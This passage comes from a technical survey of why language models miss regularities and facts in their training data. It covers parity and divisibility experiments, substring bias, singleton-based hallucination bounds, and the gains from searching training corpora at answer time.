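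In a harder version, only some of the bits matter, and the learner has to find out which. If every answer is correct, linear algebra solves this from slightly more examples than there are bits. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that the problem is believed to be computationally hard for any learner if some answers are wrong. The period-3 wave is also noisy, because numbers with all three remainders occur in the corpus, but it involves only about ten words, and a histogram is enough to reveal it. So the pattern can be learned, but the model did not learn it.

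How often the training examples repeat also matters. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) trained a small GPT-style model on parity for a fixed number of steps. With 2,400 examples of an 18-bit parity, the model fitted 99.3 per cent of the training set but got only 53.7 per cent of new cases right. When every example was new, it could not fit the training data for parities of 12 bits or more. A training set of 8,000 examples, which the model saw repeatedly, worked best.

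### Larger models and longer training

Ranga and colleagues used a single model size, so their experiment can't show whether a larger model would learn the threes. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, studied a similar failure across a wide range of model sizes. He trained transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million. In base 10, a four-layer model learned to detect only common factors made up of 2s and 5s. It answered 5 for pairs whose greatest common divisor was 15, and 10 for pairs where it was 30.

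In base 30, where the last digit also shows whether a number is divisible by 3, the model learned the pattern of threes as well. Model size hardly affected the results. Accuracy in base 30 was 93.3 per cent with fewer than 300,000 parameters and 93.4 per cent with 714 million.

Longer training sometimes helped, but only in large bases, and the improvement was sudden. In base 1,000, the loss stayed flat for about 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each. Accuracy on pairs with a greatest common divisor of 3 then rose from 0.2 to 93 per cent within five epochs.

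In base 10, when Charton included as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones in the training data, the model found 48 of the greatest common divisors up to 100, compared with 13 before. Only 15 numbers up to 100 have no prime factors except 2 and 5, so the model must also have learned divisors with other prime factors. In the period-3 corpus, only about one number in 2,000 is below 1,000, so the model was trained on few of the short numbers on which the rule is easier to learn. Adding more would be a sensible next experiment, although it would also change the distribution the model is supposed to learn.

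Models trained on ordinary text sometimes encode a number's remainder when divided by 3. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to the vectors for number tokens below 1,000 and scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Parameters | Remainder by 10 | Remainder by 3 | Remainder by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
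| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

Mamba-2.8B, which is not a transformer, scored 99.4 on remainders after division by 3, while the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B scored 48.5, so size does not fully explain the scores. A thousand tokens are few enough for a model to learn something about each from the text around it, so these scores don't show that it can add up remainders across several tokens. For numbers up to 999,999, which span two or three tokens, probes for the remainder after division by 7 performed at chance in all seven models tested, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The published results for these longer numbers do not include division by 3.

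Fu and colleagues also trained models only on addition. In base 10, the number vectors encoded remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while in base 15 they encoded remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. This fits the last-digit explanation, since in base 15 a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 3.

### Written-out steps

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of adding up remainders in *Ceiling of a Task*. They trained small transformers to add a sequence of numbers modulo 60, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 60. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can represent this calculation. But when the models were trained only on the final answer, their accuracy stayed at chance (1 in 60), even for sequences of eight numbers. When they were trained on the correct running total at every position, they solved the task at lengths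 up to 128, still without writing anything down before answering.

Parity gave similar results. Models trained on the answer alone reached 66 per cent accuracy at eight bits and 50 per cent, the level of chance, at greater lengths. With running totals as targets, 15 of 18 training runs reached at least 99.7 per cent. Models that learned to write out the running totals before answering were right every time, at every length up to 256. Longer training on answers alone did not help. On a related target, also a parity of the input, models were still at chance after 120,000 steps, compared with 6,000 to 10,000 steps in the main runs for those lengths.

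Theory partly supports this. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derived an upper bound on a model's error on new parity examples. The bound grows exponentially with length when the model answers directly, but only linearly when it writes out the steps. An upper bound does not prove that direct learning must fail. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps and then give the answer in a single step. This proof and the experiments with running totals both suggest that the steps matter most as a training signal.

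The number corpus contains no such signal. The text of "one hundred and fifty four thousand and twenty nine" does not show a running total, and the model cannot write one because it must continue with the next word of the number. Reasoning before an answer may help an assistant work out a remainder when someone asks for it, but it would not correct the probabilities that a base model gives to the numbers.

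Writing out their reasoning helps models unevenly. He and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 2025 on parity, using a story about a coin that is either flipped or left alone at each step, and allowed up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 99 per cent with four steps and 51 per cent with sixteen, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 64 and 91 per cent. When filler replaced the reasoning, both scored close to 50 per cent. On ordinary addition, *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that written working changed the order in which models learned the digits of a sum, but neither written working nor an increase from 10 million to 100 million parameters made that order match the way people add column by column.

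### Too much probability for "one"

The models also consistently overestimated the probability of short numbers. After training on the uniform distribution, they gave each number from "one" to "ten", and each multiple of ten up to "one hundred", more than the correct probability of one in two million. The excess was largest for "one". These numbers often occur inside longer ones, as in "two hundred and one", so Ranga and colleagues describe the mistake as a bias towards frequent substrings. The mistake appeared even when the training data contained every number once, and it also appeared with the period-10 wave.

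The loss helps explain why training does not remove it. Of the numbers in the language, 1,101,101 begin with "one", and only the number "one" itself ends there. The correct probability of stopping after an opening "one" is therefore about 0.0000009, although stopping is usually right when "one" comes late in a longer number. Suppose the model generalises slightly from those cases and raises the probability to 0.00001. The number "one" then becomes eleven times too likely, but the average loss at that point rises by only about 0.000007 nats, which leaves gradient descent very little to correct.

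Ranga and colleagues suggest that natural-language models have the same bias, but their evidence is indirect. They cite Gupta and colleagues, who found that language models favour heads when predicting coin tosses and that "heads" is also more common in training data. But "heads" does not occur inside "tails", so the example shows only a broader effect than substring bias, in which a common word can get too much probability in the wrong context.

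They moved a step closer to ordinary text by joining several numbers, separated by full stops, into passages. The probabilities for the first number stayed close to the original distribution. They take this as support for estimating how common an English sentence is from its probability at the start of a document. However, the numbers in a passage are drawn independently, whereas the opening sentence of a real document usually differs from the rest.

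The argument from the loss applies to any text that rarely stands alone but often begins or ends something longer, so a similar bias in English is plausible. But capital letters, punctuation and the preceding sentences might prevent it, since they give a model clues that the number language lacks. A direct test would count how often short sentences such as "I know" stand alone in a corpus, and compare those frequencies with the probabilities from a base model trained on the same corpus.

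## Rare sequences and facts that appear only once

A training set could cover about a tenth of the number language, but no corpus covers a comparable share of English. People constantly write sentences that nobody has written before. Each one is extremely improbable, but together they account for much of the probability of the language. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

Raw counts can't distinguish one unseen sentence from another. A grammatical but odd sentence about a pond full of Diet Coke and a string of random syllables both have a count of zero, but a neural network can give them very different probabilities. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) tests such probabilities on a heavy-tailed language constructed so that its true probabilities are known. Svete and colleagues later took a similar approach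 with n-gram languages.

### A language made from a model

They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences of web text and then treated that model as the language. Sampling from it produced fairly natural sentences, and its own probabilities were correct by definition. They trained new models on a million of these sentences, including several GPT-2s and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. For each of 500,000 test sentences they calculated

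error(x) = log q(x) − log p(x),

where p(x) is the true probability and q(x) is the new model's. The models underestimated most of the test sentences, and the rarer the sentence, the larger the error.

Some of this underestimation was unavoidable, because the average error over sentences drawn from the language is exactly minus the KL divergence, which is negative for every imperfect model. Rare sentences also tend to be long, and errors add up over tokens. How the errors changed with training and where the missing probability went are more informative.

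After about five passes through the data, GPT-2 medium gave the training sentences almost the right probabilities, whether they were common or rare, but its probabilities for test sentences stayed too low. Training on 30 million fresh sentences reduced the error at first, but then the improvement levelled off. A shortage of parameters can't be the reason, because the language was itself defined by a GPT-2 medium, so a model of the same size could represent it exactly. As with the random n-gram languages, training did not find the right weights.

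To find where the missing probability went, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, each time swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token. The model trained on 30 million sentences gave the heavily edited strings too much probability. It did not overestimate the probability of common sentences, so the probability missing from real but rare sentences had gone to nonsense. The underestimation was worse in languages with lower entropy. LeBrun and colleagues warn that text generated by a GPT-2 model probably has less structure than human language, so the effect in English could differ in size.

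### Larger models

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measures a related symptom on real text. It compares a model's average uncertainty about the next token while generating text with its average loss on human text. The two should be equal, but they diverge if the model generates implausible tokens and then has to continue from them.

The tests covered base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the models' uncertainty about their own text kept rising. On Wikipedia articles and stories, this uncertainty rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. The gap between the uncertainty and the loss shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05 on these two datasets, and −0.3 on computer code. Newer model families had a somewhat better exponent on text,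 about −0.13. Even with an exponent of −0.1, cutting the gap to a tenth would take a ten-billion-fold increase in model size. Instruction tuning reduced the uncertainty, but it raised the loss on human text and left the largest models with too little uncertainty.

Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement by the number of things that a corpus contains only once.

### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

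Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much of a distribution a sample has missed, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose that each observation is an independent draw and that item i has probability pᵢ. The chance that n draws all miss item i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of the missed items, known as the missing mass, is

M(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Now make one more draw and count the singletons, the items that occur exactly once. Any of the n + 1 draws could be the one that produces item i, so it is a singleton with probability (n + 1)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all items and dividing by the number of draws gives

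expected singletons / (n + 1) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ = M(n).

*Forking* (2026) uses the same identity for the tokens that can follow a given context. The intuition comes from hiding one observation at random and checking whether its item appears in the rest of the sample. If it doesn't, the item is a singleton.

For example, if 20,000 of the 100,000 birthday statements in a collection concern a person whose birthday appears only once, the estimate of the missing mass is 20 per cent. About one in five new statements should therefore concern a person whose birthday is not in the collection. With this many independent draws, the estimate is within 2.3 percentage points of the truth with 99 per cent probability, whatever the distribution. Statements in real corpora are not independent, because people copy text from one web page to another. Developers then delete duplicates, which can turn a repeated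 fact into one that appears only once.

The estimate also implies that more data can help only slowly. If the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, the share of singletons among m observations falls as m^(1/α − 1). Cao and colleagues measured α from word frequencies. It was about 1.11 for the stories, so a thousand times more data would only halve the singleton share. For code it was 1.5, and the same increase would cut the share to a tenth. The exponents they measured for the uncertainty gap were close to these predictions, but they used only three datasets.

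### A lower bound on false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the singleton count to bound how often a base model produces plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. The bound covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't cover arithmetic, where a rule settles the answer. They make four main assumptions:

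- Documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and each contains at most one fact.
- Everything in the training data is true.
- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and they have the same expected probability of appearing in a document.

The proof first shows that a calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much probability in total as they really have, or 20 per cent in the birthday example. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and almost all of them are false, so almost all of that 20 per cent goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version, with 99 per cent probability,

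hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n.

This version of the bound is too weak for birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound falls below zero. It works better for statements with many more false variants, such as statements about who ate what, where, when and why.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that does suit birthdays. The model receives a prompt, such as a person's name, and the right answer to each prompt is random and independent of the others. With N training examples and 364 wrong answers per prompt, again with 99 per cent probability,

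error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ is the miscalibration. With 100,000 examples, the third term is 0.33 and the bound is still useless. With a billion examples, it shrinks to 0.005, and a calibrated model must give a wrong date in at least 18.9 per cent of its responses. The popular summary, that 20 per cent singletons means at least 20 per cent errors, is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections.

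No general lower bound on the error rate of calibrated models could be much higher than the singleton rate. Both papers describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is about equal to the singleton rate. It memorises every fact it has seen and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the alternatives.

The bound applies even to a model that remembers every birthday in its corpus, including those that appear only once, because the errors concern people whose birthdays are missing. Separately, real models learn rare facts poorly. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, compared models trained on the same corpus and found that most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on infrequent ones, so some learned rare facts better from the same data. Recall also depends on model size, which *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines with topic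 frequency in a single formula. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that models often store rare facts without being able to recall them.

Counting is less useful here than it was with the random languages or the pattern of threes. It can show that a fifth of the probability belongs to people whose birthdays are not in the corpus, but it can't reveal any of those birthdays. A network of any size has the same limit, because the corpus doesn't contain them.

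### Calibration and "I don't know"

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to statements. If a model is calibrated, the statements to which it gives some probability z also have an average probability of z in the true distribution. This requires very little knowledge, since a model that gives every statement the same probability is calibrated.

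Kalai and colleagues assume even less. For birthdays, they consider only responses that the model gives a probability above 1/364. Let a be the share of such responses in the training distribution, b their share in the model's own output, and δ the difference between the two. Training should bring δ close to zero if the network is flexible enough to multiply all its probabilities above 1/364 by a factor s and rescale the total to 1. At s = 1, the loss changes at the rate b − a, so if the two shares differ, a slight change in s lowers the loss.

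A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated. If the training text gives a date in response to 70 per cent of birthday questions, this model has a δ of 0.7, which is enough to cancel the bound. A model that only repeats facts from its corpus also makes no errors but isn't calibrated, because it gives unseen facts no probability when they should have 20 per cent.

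Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but the model then matches the training text less closely. They point to GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They argue that hallucination persists after post-training partly because of how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess scores better on average. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

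### Tests with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate by changing how often facts repeat. They first trained bigram models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This gap between the two rates is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

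This result supports the theorem less than it seems to. A bigram model predicts each field from only the one before it, so it can combine the year of one drama with the director of another even if both films appear many times. A higher singleton rate also means there are more distinct records to mix up, which alone could increase the errors.

The experiments with neural networks are more relevant. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two T5 models and two GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating a small share of the examples. When they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training, the smaller T5's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 per cent, and its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

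The results were different for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current language models. Late repetition increased its hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10 per cent. The theorem doesn't predict this difference, because it shows only that miscalibration makes a lower error rate possible. Miao and Kearns used the bound to choose what to vary and did not test the inequality itself.

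### Unseen facts that a model can guess

Many unseen facts are not arbitrary. A chemist can't be sure that an untested compound is stable, but some compounds are much more likely to be stable than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that the original theory leaves almost no room for discovery because it makes every unseen statement equally likely to be true. Their version adds a set of plausible statements, each with a substantial chance of being true. A model that draws on this set should produce one falsehood for each discovery if that chance is one half, and nine if it is one in ten.

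They tested this by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose chemical formulas with specified properties. The training data came from a November 2024 database snapshot, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once, and the models recovered more of the new formulas as this share rose. A similar experiment on edits to DNA sequences had the same result. On unseen materials from the 2024 snapshot, gpt-oss-20b produced more discoveries and more hallucinations as the share rose. When they trained on the same examples three or five times, a higher share worsened calibration and no longer increased the number of discoveries.

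Uzunoglu and colleagues varied how many groups of related facts had a single member, which is not quite the same as the singleton rate in the theorem. Iron and oxygen form several compounds, so a combination of elements can occur many times even if each formula occurs only once. They also ran a version with a fixed number of combinations, to rule out variety as the cause, and discoveries still rose. But in that version, raising the singleton share from 0 to 40 per cent also raised the number of examples in each remaining combination from two to six, so the singletons may not be the only cause.

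Unlike a count, a large model can use patterns in known compounds to rank unknown ones, but the ranking doesn't show for certain which of the top candidates are real.

### Objections to the theorem

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that "fact" has an unusual meaning in the theorem, namely any statement that the source of the training data could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that could never appear there would count as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala chose this idealisation to show that errors arise even from perfect training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data contain falsehoods.

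Das and Srivastava also asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They proved that, if all statements outside the training data are equally likely to be true, any model that gives some probability to such statements will very probably hallucinate. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model stops producing new statements. But in this result, a model "hallucinates" if it gives any falsehood a probability above zero, which almost every language model does. Their bounds on the rate of hallucination are more useful. These depend on how much probability the model gives to unseen statements and, unlike one of the original bounds, don't weaken as the corpus grows.

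Many hallucinations have causes that the theorem doesn't cover. References to published articles usually appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested another by giving a description of a scientist that fitted two people, then adding a fact that ruled one out. Across eight model configurations, the error rate ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent, and many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. These findings are consistent with the theorem, which gives a minimum for one source of error, but they mean a singleton count can't predict a model's total error rate.

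It is also hard to check whether large base models are calibrated in the sense that Kalai and Vempala require. The same fact can be worded in many ways, and Kalai and Vempala concede that adding up the probabilities of all the wordings is impractical for many models. GPT-4's multiple-choice results are only indirect evidence. The theorem also subtracts miscalibration from its lower bound on errors regardless of its direction, even though a model that assigns too much probability to nonsense, like those LeBrun and colleagues studied, will make more errors as a result.

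Some of the disagreement comes from the word "calibration". *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026) treats hallucination as a form of miscalibration, whereas in the theorem calibration forces a model to hallucinate. Both can be right, because matching the distribution of text and expressing the right amount of confidence are different standards, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example. An assistant that answers "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday expresses its confidence well but matches the distribution of text poorly.

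## Searching the training data again at answer time

If a model had learned everything useful in its training corpus, searching the same corpus while it answers would add nothing. In practice the search nearly always helps, and the gain is an imperfect measure of how much training missed. Unlike the histogram for the pattern of threes, this measure doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which regularity to look for. It is imperfect because a gain can arise in several ways, and not all of them involve information that the model failed to learn.

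### Nearest neighbours in the training set

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, combined a trained transformer with a search of its own training text, a method they called kNN-LM. They ran the model over the whole training set once more and stored its internal state at every position, together with the token that came next. To predict a token in new text, the program finds the 1,024 stored states closest to the current one. It gives neighbour i a weight of e^(−dᵢ), where dᵢ is the squared distance, so close matches count for far more than distant ones. The neighbours' probability for token y, written r(y), is the share of the total weight held by neighbours that y followed. The final prediction mixes this with the model's own probability q(y):

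p(y) = λ r(y) + (1 − λ) q(y).

On Wikipedia text, λ = 0.25 worked best. In one example, the model had to predict the word "development" after "a significant impact on the" in an article about a New Zealand rugby team's 1888–89 tour. The model alone gave "development" a probability of 0.12. The search found a training sentence about the same team's captain with almost the same wording, so the neighbours gave it 0.998. With λ = 0.25, the mixture gives 0.34.

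A language model with 247 million parameters, trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, had a perplexity of 18.65 on new articles. Searching the training text again at answer time lowered this to 16.12. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so the loss fell by about 0.15 nats per token.

Khandelwal and colleagues largely ruled out lack of capacity as the explanation. They trained the same network without dropout, a technique that limits memorisation by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Its training loss reached zero, which showed that it had room for the whole corpus. Mixing this memorising model with the original improved perplexity on the validation set by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the search. The memorising model helped so little because it had not learned which new contexts resembled which old ones.

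*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) found that much of the gain doesn't require a search. In their version, the search lowered perplexity from 21.75 to about 19.1. They then replaced it with a second output layer, trained on the same corpus, which read the internal state just before the network's last processing step. Mixing the two layers' predictions gave a perplexity of 20.35, which they calculated as about 55 per cent of the gain. So some of the missing structure was already in the internal states, and the original output layer wasn't fully using it. Part of the improvement may also come from averaging, which tends to cancel some of two predictors' errors regardless of what either has learned.

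Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the idea that the search simply looks up the most relevant passages. Finding the exact nearest neighbours gave a perplexity of 19.74, worse than the 19.17 from a faster, approximate search. Xu and colleagues suggest that the approximation errors help prevent overfitting. Still, a larger store of training examples kept helping right up to the full corpus, and adding parameters to the second output layer did not close the remaining gap.

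Better next-token probabilities did not always make the models more useful. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that the method can make generated text worse. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) tested it on 22 datasets with models of seven to eight billion parameters. The method could help with tasks that depend on memory but did little for reasoning, and some of its correct answers came from accidental associations.

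### Counting the longest match

Khandelwal and colleagues also tried mixing in ordinary n-gram counts, which improved perplexity by only 0.2. Counting did much better once Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit on n and used far more text. Their predictor takes the longest ending of the current context that occurs anywhere in the corpus and counts what followed it:

P(y) = count(longest matching ending, then y) / count(longest matching ending).

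Sorting every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that begins there puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so finding the first and last is enough to count them. This avoids storing a table of all phrase counts, which would be impossibly large. The search takes about 20 milliseconds, and the indexes built this way cover five trillion tokens.

The prediction tests used the Pile, a public collection of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The longest match gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47 per cent of cases, against 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. When the corpus contained only one continuation of the matching text, that continuation was right 75 per cent of the time. The longest match was right more than 20 per cent of the time even on tokens to which Llama 2, a family of neural models,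 gave very low probability.

GPT-Neo and GPT-J are the most relevant models because they were trained on the Pile. Mixing in the counts lowered perplexity from 14.08 to 10.79 for the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, and from 6.51 to 5.85 for the largest, with 6.7 billion. These are reductions in loss of 0.27 and 0.11 nats per token, so exact counting still found something missing from the larger model's predictions, though less than for the smaller model.

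The benefit of adding the counts depends on the test text. With a larger reference collection, they reduced the loss of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter model by about 0.21 nats per token on the Pile's test set, and by between 0 and 0.05 on Wikipedia articles written after the collection was complete. A learned rule for when to trust the counts raised the Wikipedia reduction to between 0.03 and 0.18. The Pile's test set comes from the same sources and period as its training set, so much of the larger reduction probably comes from passages that recur almost word for word. Such repetition is a real regularity of the corpus, and exact matching is well suited to it, but gains from it are weak evidence that the model missed anything more general. Liu and colleagues also warn that the combined predictor can disrupt generated text, because a long match sometimes leads to an irrelevant word.

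### What retrieval is worth in training compute

Most current systems instead find whole documents related to a question and put the text into the prompt, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* to estimate how much of the value in a corpus goes unused in training. They trained five models on up to 1.6 trillion tokens, drawn from a collection of about 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and mathematics. One small network then searched the collection for the 100 documents most similar to each question, and a second ranked them by relevance.

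Their main test was MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Accuracy alone | With retrieval | Compute multiplier | Avoidable errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 147 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.28 | 26% |
| 12.6 billion | 252 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.17 | 27% |
| 23.3 billion | 503 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.74 | 28% |
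| 36.8 billion | 786 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.23 | 29% |
| 77.8 billion | 1,573 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.88 | 31% |

To calculate the multiplier, Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to the accuracy of the five models without retrieval, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.797 (log₁₀ C − 22.39))).

The curve starts at 25 per cent, the score from guessing, and levels off at 94 per cent rather than 100 because some MMLU questions have faulty answer keys. The largest model used 7.34 × 10²³ operations. According to the curve, a model without retrieval would need 2.11 × 10²⁴ operations to reach 81.9 per cent, or 2.88 times as many. The average multiplier over the five models is 4.86.

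Part of the fall to 2.88 comes from the fit, so it is not clear evidence that larger models miss less of what is in their training data. The curve predicts 77.7 per cent accuracy for the largest model without retrieval, but the model scored 76.3. Using the curve to convert both accuracies to compute, instead of only the one with retrieval, gives multipliers of 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0, which fall steeply at first and then barely change. Matching the largest model with retrieval would also take far more compute than any model in the study used, so the multiplier for that model is an extrapolation.

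The gain from retrieval fell steadily from 11.9 to 5.5 percentage points as model size increased, but larger models also had fewer errors left to correct. The table's last column gives the share of avoidable errors that retrieval corrected, calculated by dividing each gain by the gap between the model's accuracy without retrieval and the 94 per cent ceiling. This share rises slightly with model size.

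### Leaked answers and unseen documents

Retrieval could raise scores simply by finding the test questions. Fang and colleagues found 14.1 per cent of MMLU and 32 per cent of Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, in their training data. They removed every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question, or 26 tokens with a Math-500 problem, and searched again. The gain on MMLU barely changed, while the gain on Math-500 shrank but remained substantial. Copied questions therefore can't be the main explanation for the gain on MMLU, although a filter for exact matches would miss reworded questions.

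Some of the gain from retrieval could come from documents the model had never seen, since the smallest model trained on the equivalent of about an eighth of the collection but could search all of it. To check this, Fang and colleagues rebuilt the exact text that model had trained on and searched only that. Its MMLU accuracy was 58.6 per cent, compared with 60.6 with the full collection and 48.7 with no search, so about five-sixths of the gain came from documents already used in training. For the larger models, they searched random samples matching the size of the training text instead of the exact text, and MMLU results were again close to those from the full collection.

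Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts, depended much more on what was in the store. More than 70 per cent of its answers are on Wikipedia, and the two smallest models had trained on only part of Wikipedia. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a public model, retrieval raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 1.5 to 74 per cent. Llama's training data are not public, so this result can't show how much its training missed. Accuracy also varied with the version of Wikipedia, from 55.4 per cent with a standard extraction from 2023 to 69.0 per cent with one from 2025 that kept more of the tables and information boxes. Some of the facts in those tables and boxes may never have been in the text that models train on.

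A comparison of two web collections supports the idea that training misses usable information. Models trained on DCLM scored 53.4 per cent on MMLU, while models of the same size trained on FineWeb-edu scored 42.9 per cent. But when Llama 3.1 8B searched each collection at answer time, it scored about the same with FineWeb-edu (76.6 per cent) as with DCLM (76.4 per cent). FineWeb-edu evidently contains the relevant material in a form that a model can use when searching, even though models learn less from it in training.

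Retrieval helped more in science, technology and mathematics, where the average multiplier was 6.16, than in the humanities, where it was 2.52. The curves for the two groups differ, but the gap also appears in the raw scores, where retrieval added 6.5 points in the sciences and 3.0 in the humanities for the largest model. This pattern is harder to explain as missing facts, because retrieval might be expected to help most with questions that depend on remembering details. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge may be harder to absorb in training, or that the extra text gives the model more room to process the question. A retrieved page that works through a similar problem could also show the model a method.

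Some of the gain in science subjects came from text the model had not seen in training. In high-school physics, the smallest model gained 16.9 points from the full collection but only 5.7 from a sample the size of its training data. In college physics, the two gains were much closer, at 16.8 and 14.2.

### Old documents and new ones

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, compared seen and unseen documents more systematically. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of DCLM. For the larger models, they built one store from documents used in training and another from held-back documents, and kept the rest of the search the same. They call the gain from retrieving training documents the access benefit, and the additional gain from retrieving held-back ones the novelty premium.

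For models of 728 million to 3 billion parameters, old documents gave 72 to 92 per cent of the median gain from new documents. The extra gain from new documents was largest for models with little training and generally approached zero as training increased.

This seems to be the reverse of what a theory of gradual absorption predicts. If a model knew its old documents better after more training, looking them up should become less useful, while looking up new ones should stay as useful. One possible reason is that the two stores came from the same web collection. A held-back page often repeats what many training pages contain, so the more pages a model has trained on, the less likely a held-back page is to add anything. A "new" document in this experiment need not contain a new fact.

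Singh and colleagues measured the gain by the perplexity of the correct answer, which depends only on the probability the model gives to that answer. Suppose a passage on the right topic raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.03 and that of a wrong one from 0.02 to 0.06. The perplexity of the correct answer falls by two-thirds, but the wrong answer is still twice as probable. In the study, perplexity improved more for smaller and less-trained models on most benchmarks, whereas accuracy improved more for larger and better-trained models on the six multiple-choice tests where the researchers could fit it. The range of 72 to 92 per cent therefore doesn't show that old documents preserve the same share of the gain in correct answers.

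A store with one token per model parameter gave a median of 91 per cent of the largest gain observed. For the model with a billion parameters, that is a random sample of a billion tokens of web text, or 1 per cent of its training corpus. A sample this small will seldom contain the answer to a particular factual question. Singh and colleagues read the passages retrieved for factual questions and found that many were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Much of the gain in perplexity probably comes from the topic and wording of the passages, and only part of it from facts that the model lacked.

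### Extra processing and reminders

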